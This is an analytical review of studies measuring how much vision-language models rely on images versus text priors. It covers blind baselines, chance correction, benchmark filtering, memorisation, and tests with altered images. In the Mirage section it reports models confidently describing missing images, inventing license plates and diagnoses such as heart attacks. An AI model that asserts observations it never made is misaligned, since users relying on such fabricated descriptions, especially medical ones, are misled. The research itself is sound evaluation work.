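Researchers can send the question alone or replace the image with something uninformative. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open VLMs with no image, a plain white image and random noise. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, argue that blank images are so unlike normal input that models may respond to them unpredictably, so they used an image from another question instead. This keeps the input normal, but an unrelated image can push the model toward a wrong answer that it wouldn't have given with no image.

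How the image is removed affects the score. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems. It scored 17.5% with the diagrams, 9.0% with a gray canvas and 6.8% with no image.

Fu and colleagues also replaced the images with captions from another model. In about a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the VLM did at least as well with the caption as with the image. This comparison measures how much of the necessary information fits into a short text, rather than a language prior, because a caption describes the image. Captions can also be wrong. One described a half-hidden yellow cube as "cylindrical or rounded", and the VLM answered that it was a cylinder.

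A model may also decline to answer when the image is missing, and most scoring counts that as an error. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked five models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks without the images. On TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photographs, the models declined 49% of the questions on average and returned nothing for another 18%. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of all the questions without images, and to 38% even with them. Low accuracy without images can therefore result from refusals or a technical fault, so it doesn't prove that the model has no useful prior.

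### Subtracting chance

A plain ratio of accuracy without the images to accuracy with them can make a model seem less dependent on the images than it is, because the ratio counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 70% on yes/no questions with the images. Flipping a coin would score 50%, which is 71% of the model's accuracy, even though a coin has no information about the answers.

Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting chance from both scores:

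retention = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c).

Here a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/k for questions with k options and zero for free-form answers. The coin's retention is (50 − 50) / (70 − 50), or zero.

The correction can change which benchmarks seem to need the image. Without images, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which covers visual mathematics. After the correction, these figures fell to 27% and 66%. The corrected figures differ more because the model's accuracy with images was only about 1.3 times chance on BLINK, compared with about 1.8 times on MathVerse. When a model barely beats chance with the image, the corrected figure is unstable because its denominator is small.

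Free-form questions need no correction for chance, and correct answers given without the image are harder to dismiss as guessing. Ye and colleagues removed the images from free-form questions in ViRL39K, a collection of visual reasoning problems. Gemma 3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored zero without the image when asked for the coordinates of a named point in a plot.

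Subtracting 1/k corrects only for uniform guessing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task about volume whose options had a fixed layout. The model's retention would still be complete after the correction, although it apparently needed only the position of the answer. Shuffling the options would work better in such a case.

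### Filters and the models that outgrow them

In 2024, benchmark designers began using image removal to choose their questions. According to Fu and colleagues, MMStar's developers found that models could answer roughly half the items in six popular benchmarks without the image, and built a smaller benchmark of human-checked questions. For MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the specialist-knowledge test MMMU, developers removed questions that text-only models could answer and added more difficult wrong options.

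A filter of this kind depends on the abilities of the models its designers used. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) later gave GPT-5.1 the MMMU-Pro questions without the images. It answered 829 of the 1,730 correctly, or 48%, well above the 25% expected by chance on questions with four options. The newer model may know more, or it may have encountered the published questions in training, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

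### The Mirage study

Asadi and colleagues first tested whether models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, detect that an image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them as text only. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models.

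The researchers call a description of a missing image a "mirage". Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number when asked for the license plate in a photograph that didn't exist. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The medical descriptions leaned toward disease. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses often included heart attacks and skin cancers across 200 repetitions for each of five kinds of medical image.

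The main experiment measured how often such answers are right. The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (specialist medical questions). The others were MMMU-Pro and two video benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The prompt text was the same in both conditions, so it still referred to an image when none was provided.

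Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and were generally higher for the medical ones. Some of the prompts named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found in a separate test that naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. The main scores may therefore be somewhat higher than ordinary questions from users would produce.

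When the researchers added an instruction to GPT-5.1's prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher with the original prompt in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it proceeds as if it had an image, picking up patterns it doesn't use when guessing openly. The result shows that asking a model to guess can lead researchers to underestimate how much of a benchmark it can answer without the image. It is weaker evidence that the model works differently in the two cases, because it comes from a single model and the new instruction also asked for a reason.

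### A text-only model on chest X-rays

In *Mirage*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. They left out the images. On held-out questions, the model outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that resembled the benchmark's own.

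This is an older kind of blind baseline, like the question-only LSTM on VQA v1. That LSTM also outscored people, but those people hadn't seen the images, whereas the radiologists had seen the X-rays. However, the small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and neither the radiologists nor the frontier models had. The result shows that ReXVQA's answers can largely be predicted from the wording and options of its questions. It doesn't show that the frontier models used the same clues, or that the small model could diagnose anything from a patient's scan.

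Models without this training also do fairly well on ReXVQA. The five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 61% without the images and 74% with them.

### What remains after subtracting chance

Asadi and colleagues' ratio doesn't account for chance, and all the VQA-RAD questions they used have yes/no answers. They published enough figures to correct the ratio for three of the other benchmarks. The accuracies in the table come from their results, but the last two columns are calculations that don't appear in the paper. Chance is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

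| Benchmark and model | With images (%) | Without (%) | Plain ratio (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
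| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

Every corrected figure is well above zero, so the text of these benchmarks helps the models. The correction lowers the average of the nine ratios from 63% to 47%. It also widens the relative gap between Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model with images, and the other two.

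The figures contradict the paper's claim that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scores 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gains 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scores 37.9% without images and gains 39.9 points. The figures may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

### The filter in Mirage

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for removing the questions that models can answer blind. It works as follows:

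1. Each model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
2. The researcher deletes every question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, the researcher trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and any available training set, and deletes the questions that this model gets right too.
4. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

The researchers applied it to the three benchmarks in the table, without the optional step. It removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

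Lucky guesses would account for much of this. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (3/4)³ = 58%.

With five options, guessing alone would cause the filter to delete 49% of a benchmark whose text contained no clues. The observed figures are higher, as expected, because the models beat chance. However, the filter can't distinguish questions that a model worked out from the text from those it got right by luck, and adding more models makes the problem worse. With ten models and four options, guessing alone would delete 94%.

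Ahmed and colleagues checked the same rule on the five models in their study. At least one model was right without the image on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, while uniform guessing would have given 70%. For yes/no questions, the figures were 86% and 97%. They concluded that such counts are not very informative for these formats. Refusals and empty replies probably pushed the observed figures below guessing, and a limit on reply length cut off some answers. The rule flagged 17.5% of free-form questions, a more meaningful figure because guessing hardly ever works on them.

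### MicroVQA after filtering

After filtering, accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Only 240 questions were left. Random guessing among five options would usually score between 15% and 25% on that many, so none of the three models did clearly better than chance.

Judging by the paper's counts, the models seem to have made at least some use of the microscope images. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions correctly without images and about 717 with them. Even if it got all 335 right again, it must have correctly answered at least 382 of the 707 questions it had missed without the image. That is 54%, compared with the roughly 20% expected from guessing again.

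Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered only about 56 of the 240 questions left after filtering, so the filter had removed at least 326 of those 382 questions, which the model answered correctly only with the image. The filter removed them because GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered them correctly without it, possibly by luck.

The remaining questions are those that all three models got wrong without the image. Selecting them this way also favors questions that are especially hard, have misleading text or have an incorrect official answer. Models will tend to do badly on such questions even with the image, so accuracy on the filtered set reflects both how much the questions require vision and how hard they are for other reasons.

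On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, the three models still scored 67% to 73% after filtering. None of them had answered any of the remaining questions correctly without the image, so these scores are good evidence that they can use images.

Asadi and colleagues also note that filtering swapped the second- and third-place models on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models that swapped were 0.4 points apart before filtering and 2 points apart after it, on 514 questions. On MMMU-Pro, the two that swapped were 1.1 points apart after filtering, on 428 questions. Differences that small could easily be noise. The researchers say that filtered scores should be used only to compare the models used in the filtering, not as absolute measures.

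### Wording

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* examines how the wording of a question affects accuracy. Its benchmark has 540 images from 21 existing datasets. For each image, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions to go with the original one. It based three on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and the fourth on the image alone. The answers are free-form, and a language model judges whether they are correct.

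All eleven VLMs did worst on the questions written from the image alone. The summary figures of 10% to 16% for open models and 27% to 38% for proprietary ones are accuracies with the image, not losses in accuracy. The split between open and proprietary models is also less clear than these ranges suggest, because the 38% belongs to Qwen3.5-397B, which has open weights, and the highest score, 42.0%, belongs to the small open model Qwen3.5-9B.

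The researchers removed the images for only six models, all open. Their accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%, whatever the wording:

| Model | Original question, with image (%) | Original, without (%) | Image-only question, with image (%) | Image-only, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
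| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B loses 27 points between the two kinds of question with the image and only 5 without it, so guessing from the text can't explain most of the drop, though the paper presents it as a sign of reliance on text. The new questions are also harder, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the answers that Gemini wrote for the hardest set.

The low blind scores are still informative because many of the original questions come from datasets on which models do well without images when the questions are multiple-choice. Without options, models gain little from guessing, although the scores don't show how many of the errors were refusals.

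### Benchmark and subject

Madaan and colleagues compared 23 multiple-choice benchmarks by giving models the right question with the wrong image. Their main results use the majority answer of three models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. As a baseline, they replaced both the image and the question, which left the models with only the answer options. The table shows how many points the correct question added to that baseline.

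| Benchmark | Subject | Gain from the question alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D | school science diagrams | 34.9 |
| GQA | objects and relations in photographs | 26 |
| ScienceQA | school science and social studies | 17.5 |
| TextVQA | text in photographs | 12.2 |
| ChartQA | charts | 11.7 |
| MMMU | university subjects | 11.4 |

The models needed the question and the image together on only four benchmarks. Two of these, MME and POPE, include some questions with the answer "yes" and others with the answer "no" about the same images, so a model without the right image can't tell which answer applies.

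An average can also hide large differences within a benchmark. On questions about the relative location of objects in COCO photographs, the models scored 54% with the wrong image, against a baseline of 32%. On counting questions about COCO photographs, they scored 4%, against a baseline of 22%. Averaging the two results makes the text appear to give almost no advantage over the baseline.

On some benchmarks, models can instead score well without the right question. On MMBench, a general test of visual abilities, models given the right image and the wrong question scored 41 points above the baseline, because they could pick the option that matched the image. Madaan and colleagues argue that designers who focused on removing clues from the text often allowed clues in the image.

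### Model size

Fu and colleagues report that larger models depend less on images. They measure the share of accuracy lost without the image, which is 1 minus the plain ratio used in *Mirage*. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this share falls from 73–74% for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters to 68–70% for models with 30 billion. They suggest that a bigger language model can answer more questions from its existing knowledge.

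The decline is small and reverses on some of the paper's own data, and the measure doesn't correct for chance. On MMMU, the share that depends on the image rises from 5.5% to 14.7% between the 1- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3. For Qwen3-VL it stays roughly level, at 18.6%, 21.1% and 19.9% for the 2-, 8- and 30-billion versions. The model families differ more than the sizes do. All three InternVL3.5 models did better on MMMU without the image than with it, by a point or two for the 14- and 30-billion versions and by about eight points for the 1-billion version.

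In Madaan and colleagues' tests on MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 49% with the right image and 42% with the wrong one. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 42% and 35%. The larger model was better at answering from the text, and the right image added 7 points for both. Those 7 points are a smaller share of the larger model's score, so a ratio would make it look less dependent on the image. The gain in points is therefore worth reporting alongside any ratio.

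### Newer models on medical exams

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 286 questions with images from Polish exams for medical specialists, each with five options. The researchers judged that 15 could be answered from the text alone, 131 needed both the text and the image, and 140 depended mainly on the image. The table combines the first two groups. "Reasoning" means that the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

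| Model | Text important: without image (%) | Text important: with image (%) | Mainly image: without image (%) | Mainly image: with image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 74.0 | 36.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7 | 76.0 | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 82.2 | 83.6 | 42.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 80.8 | 84.3 | 54.3 | 73.6 |

In the first group, the images made little difference to the two strongest models, even though the researchers thought nearly all the questions required them. A person's judgment that a question requires its image is evidently a poor guide to whether a model needs the image to answer it.

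On questions that depend mainly on the image, GPT-5.6 Sol used images much better than the open models did. Without reasoning, it gained 29 points from the image, compared with 11 for Gemma and 7 for Qwen. Turning on reasoning raised its accuracy by 11 points without the image but by only 1.4 points with it. Reasoning therefore made the image look less important, mostly because the model got better at answering without it.

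### Where correct blind answers come from

An image-removed score combines several kinds of success, and only some of them are language priors in the sense of P(A|Q).

A model can learn which answers are common in a dataset, as the text-only X-ray model did. In the study of 3D reasoning, some VLMs always gave the same answer when they had no image, and that answer happened to match a frequent label. An unchanged score doesn't prove that a model is using this shortcut, since three models scored 0% on one of the study's tasks both with and without the image.

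Some questions ask for facts that the image only illustrates, so a model can answer them from world knowledge. Madaan and colleagues found that models correctly answered "How many layers does the earth have?" even when the picture was a diagram of a brain. In ScienceQA, the question alone accounted for most of the models' accuracy on material for grades 10 to 12. If a model can answer such a question without the image, the fault is in the benchmark rather than the model.

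Pokrywka and colleagues separately tested whether the answer options alone give away the answer, by withholding the question as well as the image. On a comparison set of text-only exam questions, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right option 42.9% of the time from the options alone, and results on the image questions were similar. One item shows a brain scan and asks which of five statements about the condition is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, while the fifth describes bleeding from veins beneath that membrane, a different condition. Someone with medical knowledge could pick the odd one out without seeing the scan or the question.

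**Memorized test items.** A model may have seen the benchmark in training. Models do better when told the benchmark's name, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that the models have learned its patterns or some of its test questions, though the name could also just indicate what style of answer to expect. Pokrywka and colleagues tested for memorization by asking models to pick out the original wording of a question from among paraphrases. Their estimates of memorization for the image questions ranged from about 8% to 19% for GPT-5.4 nano and from 15% to 29% for a Polish version of LLaVA. They consider this negligible, but the upper figures seem too high for that description. They didn't run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol.

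These sources call for different remedies. Shuffling the answer options removes clues from their position, using free-form answers removes clues from the options themselves, and writing new, private questions prevents memorization. None of these changes would stop a model from using general knowledge to answer a question such as how many layers the earth has.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest a further distinction between answering from the text and answering about an imagined picture. They collected replies from two open VLMs that had the image. They labeled a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They then used simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity. In comparisons of matched pairs of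 replies, the classifiers were right up to 98% of the time on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few textual clues, but only 57% to 77% of the time on MedXpertQA with activity from the models' main processing stream.

The researchers hypothesize that models imagine an image more often on VQA-RAD and rely on the text more often on the other benchmarks. Their labels can't establish this, because a model counts as mirage-like even if it used the X-ray properly, as long as it would have guessed the same answer without it.

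## Testing large pretrained models with altered or contradicting images

Removing the image shows what a model can answer without it. Altering the image is a stronger test because it shows whether the model's answer follows the image it is given.

An unchanged answer is stronger evidence after some alterations than after others. If a researcher blurs part of a photograph, the original answer may still be the best one. But if the researcher adds a fifth leg to a dog in the photograph and asks how many legs it has, a model that answers "four" is wrong and has failed to follow the picture.

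### Covering part of the image

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. A VLM's encoder turns the photograph into vectors, called image tokens, which the language model processes together with the question. Discarding 75% of these tokens at random lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens removed than with all of them.

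Lan and colleagues point out that discarding tokens may remove less information than it seems to, because the encoder mixes information from across the image and the surviving tokens can still carry information about regions whose own tokens are gone. They also altered the images directly. Seven open VLMs scored 94% to 98% on the original POPE images and 50% to 57% with no image. They scored 76% to 81% when black covered three-quarters of the image, and 54% to 75% when the image was three-quarters random noise.

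Lan and colleagues consider these losses small for such severe damage. But guessing scores 50% on POPE, and Qwen3-VL-32B kept 67% of its accuracy above chance with the black covering and only 22% with the noise. There is also no standard for how accurately a model should answer from a quarter of a photograph.

In a more specific test, the researchers altered only the object mentioned in the question. In photographs that contained the object, they blacked out its exact shape, blacked out a box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still answered that the object was there.

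| Model | Original (%) | Shape blacked out (%) | Box blacked out (%) | Object replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

"Yes" is often a sensible answer in the second column, because a black patch shaped like a baseball glove still looks like a glove. The box hides the outline, but a baseball player elsewhere in the picture makes a glove likely. Replacing the object removes most of these reasons to answer "yes", but LLaVA-1.5-7B still did so 63% of the time. Some of those answers could be right if the photograph contained a second object of the same kind.

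Accuracy also does not capture all of the image's influence. Lan and colleagues calculated log p(yes) − log p(no), which measures how strongly a model favors "yes". This margin shrank after every alteration, but it often stayed above zero, so the answer did not change.

### Blurring the region the question asks about

Zhang measured changes in probability across six VLMs. For each question, software found the main object mentioned and blurred that region of the image. The study then compared the model's probabilities for the next word before and after blurring:

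VSI = KL(p_original ‖ p_blurred).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang counted a model as insensitive on a question if the KL divergence was below 0.05. Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, models were insensitive on 40% to 97% of questions.

The 97% is thus the highest of 18 figures. It is the share of questions for which blurring barely changed the answer probabilities, not the share for which the answer stayed the same after an object was removed. The cutoff also allows some change. If blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80%, the divergence is about 0.04 (with natural logarithms), and the question still counts as insensitive.

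The models did use the images to some extent. In a sample of 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the regional blur on about 42% of them, but only 6% when the whole image was blurred. Insensitivity to the regional blur tended to be highest on HallusionBench, which includes charts and diagrams, where blurring one region may leave the relevant information intact.

Most of the answers that blurring barely affected were correct, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B. On POPE, the model was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions where blurring had the least effect, and on none of the fifth where it had the most. On MMVP, a test of basic visual distinctions, it was wrong on 15% of the least affected fifth and 25% of the most affected. Where blurring had little effect and the answer was correct, the model may have recognized the blurred object from its color and surroundings, or guessed.

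Zhang argues that the information reaches the model but doesn't affect its output. On 83 insensitive questions, simple classifiers were 72% to 79% accurate at telling from the encoders' features whether an image was blurred, while the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. But a detectable blur may not matter to the question. A person can notice that a spoon is out of focus and still correctly answer that there is a spoon.

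Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, also found that many answers on twelve benchmarks stay the same as the images are blurred more strongly. Confident mistakes are more worrying. Zhang gives six examples that three models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence, and where blurring the relevant region made almost no difference.

### Familiar objects with one detail changed

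Changing the correct answer avoids the problem of leftover clues. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used an image generator to draw each animal from the side and then add a leg. After people discarded the poor pictures, 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals remained.

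The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. Their accuracy on the altered ones was as follows:

| Altered picture | Average of five models (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal with an extra leg | 2.1 | 9.5 (GPT-4.1) |
| Car or shoe logo | 6.1 | 9.3 (o4-mini) |
| National flag | 9.3 | 14.6 (o4-mini) |
| Chess or xiangqi pieces | 26.3 | 44.1 (o4-mini) |
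| Game board with a row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 4.8 (o4-mini) |
| Optical illusion with the answer reversed | 23.7 | 65.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Grid with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 34.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

Vo and colleagues report an overall average of 17.05%. That figure includes illusions in their original form, on which the models did much better. Counting only the altered illusions would lower the average to about 13%.

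On the animals, 94% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs. Across all the tasks, 76% of the models' answers, counting both correct and incorrect ones, matched the expected answer. On the illusions, the models averaged 24%, far below the 50% they would get by guessing, which is similar evidence to that from the yes/no questions in VQA-CP.

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models recognized the subjects, but not that they could count the details, because a model that recognizes a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs.

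### Questions that suggest their own answer

In Vo and colleagues' test, the expected answer depends on recognizing the animal, whereas *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* presents a benchmark, ViLP, in which the question alone suggests an answer. Each of its 300 questions comes with three images, one that matches the expected answer and two that call for different ones. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck suggests a giraffe, but the picture may show an elephant or a camel with an even longer neck. Most of these images came from image generators because no such photographs exist.

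In one version of the test, the question follows a statement of fact that points to the expected answer. Models answer in a single word, and the scoring accepts synonyms.

| | Unexpected images, with the fact (%) | Unexpected images, without it (%) | Expected images, with the fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o without images | 0.0 | 0.2 | 92.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0 | 59.3 | 84.3 |
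| Llama 3.2 11B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 56.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 48.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 56.5 | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.3 | 41.5 | 81.0 |

In the second row, a control without images, GPT-4o nearly always gave the expected answer and almost never an unexpected one, so its 66% with images must come almost entirely from using them. The researchers thought the misleading fact would make the test harder. It did for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but GPT-4o improved by ten points, perhaps because the fact made clearer what the question was about.

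The scores also reflect how well a model follows instructions. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.7% on the unexpected images and 3.0% on the expected ones, often because it wrote a detailed analysis instead of one word. Accuracy alone can't distinguish such a failure from an answer that follows the prior.

### Comparing a model with its own guess

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that every model expects the same answer. In their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, they first prompt each model for the answer it expects. The benchmark has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about rare but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. The images are web photographs, supplemented by generated pictures.

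Each model answers every question twice, first without the image and then with it. The Prior Adherence Rate (PAR) is the share of questions on which the model repeats its first answer. It leaves out questions that the model got right without the image, since the prior and the picture don't conflict there. With a_B for the answer without the image, a_V for the answer with it and a* for the correct answer,

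PAR = (number of questions with a_B ≠ a* and a_V = a_B) / (number of questions with a_B ≠ a*).

In one item, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114, and the question asks what he wrote. The item counts toward a model's PAR if the model chooses 114 both with and without the picture, and counts as correct if the model switches to 110 when shown the picture.

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions without the images and happens to get four right, leaving 96. With the images, it repeats its earlier wrong answer on 24 of those, answers 66 correctly and chooses a different wrong option on six. Its PAR is 24/96, or 25%, and its accuracy on the same questions is 66/96, or 69%.

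These invented figures are close to the real ones for GPT-5.5, the best of the 24 models tested. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of a model's errors in which it repeated its own guess.

| Model | PAR (%) | Correct (%) | Errors that repeat the guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6 | 68.0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 | 89 |
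| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0 | 63.0 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3 | 54.9 | 87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7 | 51.3 | 88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.1 | 25.4 | 90 |

If the wrong answers were random, only about a third would repeat the guess, because each question has three wrong options. The better models make fewer errors, but most of those errors still repeat the guess. Some of the repetition may come from a preference for a particular option letter, which would also raise PAR.

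Ma and colleagues also measured how far the image moved the probability of the correct answer:

VIG = ln[p_V / (1 − p_V)] − ln[p_B / (1 − p_B)].

Here p_V and p_B are the probabilities of the correct answer with and without the image. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Even for the weakest model, the half-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, the median was 1.99, meaning that the image typically multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about seven. Yet this model was right only 21% of the time, so the image influenced its answers but usually not enough to overcome its prior. NaturalBench found something similar in its paired photographs.

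### Estimating size from a photograph

Researchers can also deal with leftover clues by choosing questions that can't be answered from any single clue. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek et al., 2026) asks models for the height, width or depth of objects in centimeters. A single photograph doesn't determine an object's real size, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one farther away. A model therefore has to combine imperfect clues, including the usual size of such objects, their surroundings and the perspective. If it relies on one of these clues, removing that clue should change its estimate.

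The researchers measured objects in 70 everyday scenes with a tape measure and wrote 331 questions about them. They also took 10,482 questions from Objectron, a collection of video frames that each focus on an object from one of nine categories. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true size.

| | Everyday scenes: text only (%) | Everyday scenes: with image (%) | Objectron: text only (%) | Objectron: with image (%) |
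|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 39.3 | – | – |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 36.9 | – | 32.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.8 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.8 | 30.8 | 22.5 | 38.9 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 19.0 | 20.9 | 24.6 | 30.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 14.0 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 18.1 |

On the everyday scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 scored higher without images than all 12 open VLMs did with them. On Objectron, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-VL-235B beat ChatGPT 5.5's text-only score. But these are different models, and ChatGPT 5.5 may encode more information about the sizes of things. Comparing each VLM with its own text-only score is a better measure of what the image adds. On the everyday scenes, the image added 10 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, 6 for Qwen3.5-397B and none for LLaVA-1.6.

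The person who took the test with the photographs scored only 2.4 points more than ChatGPT 5.5 did without them. Typical sizes are evidently the most useful clue, so a good text-only score isn't evidence of a fault here. However, the person's average error was smaller, at 6.5 cm compared with 9.5 cm.

Meivar and colleagues then altered the images to find out which visual clues the VLMs used. They covered everything except either the object named in the question or a different object from the same scene. When only the different object was visible, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy fell by 20 points, and eight of the 12 models did clearly worse. The question still named the original object, so these models must have been using the image as well.

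Perspective seemed to matter much less. Bending the whole image like a distorting lens clearly lowered accuracy in both directions for only one of the 12 models. Enlarging the visible object by 40% typically left estimates unchanged. That may be reasonable, because an object doesn't grow when a photographer moves closer, and the gray background gave no other indication of scale.

Meivar and colleagues conclude that a VLM bases its estimate mostly on knowledge about the type of object and selectively adjusts the estimate using the image. This fits the results, although it means the models use the image mainly to recognize the object.

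### Whether different models give the same wrong answer

In Vo and colleagues' tests, each of the five VLMs gave the expected wrong answer 74% to 77% of the time, averaged over the seven tasks. Any two of them must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 48% of the questions. Because the models come from three developers, this overlap is strong evidence of a shared tendency. But the researchers designed every question to have one obvious wrong answer, and agreement on ordinary questions could be much lower.

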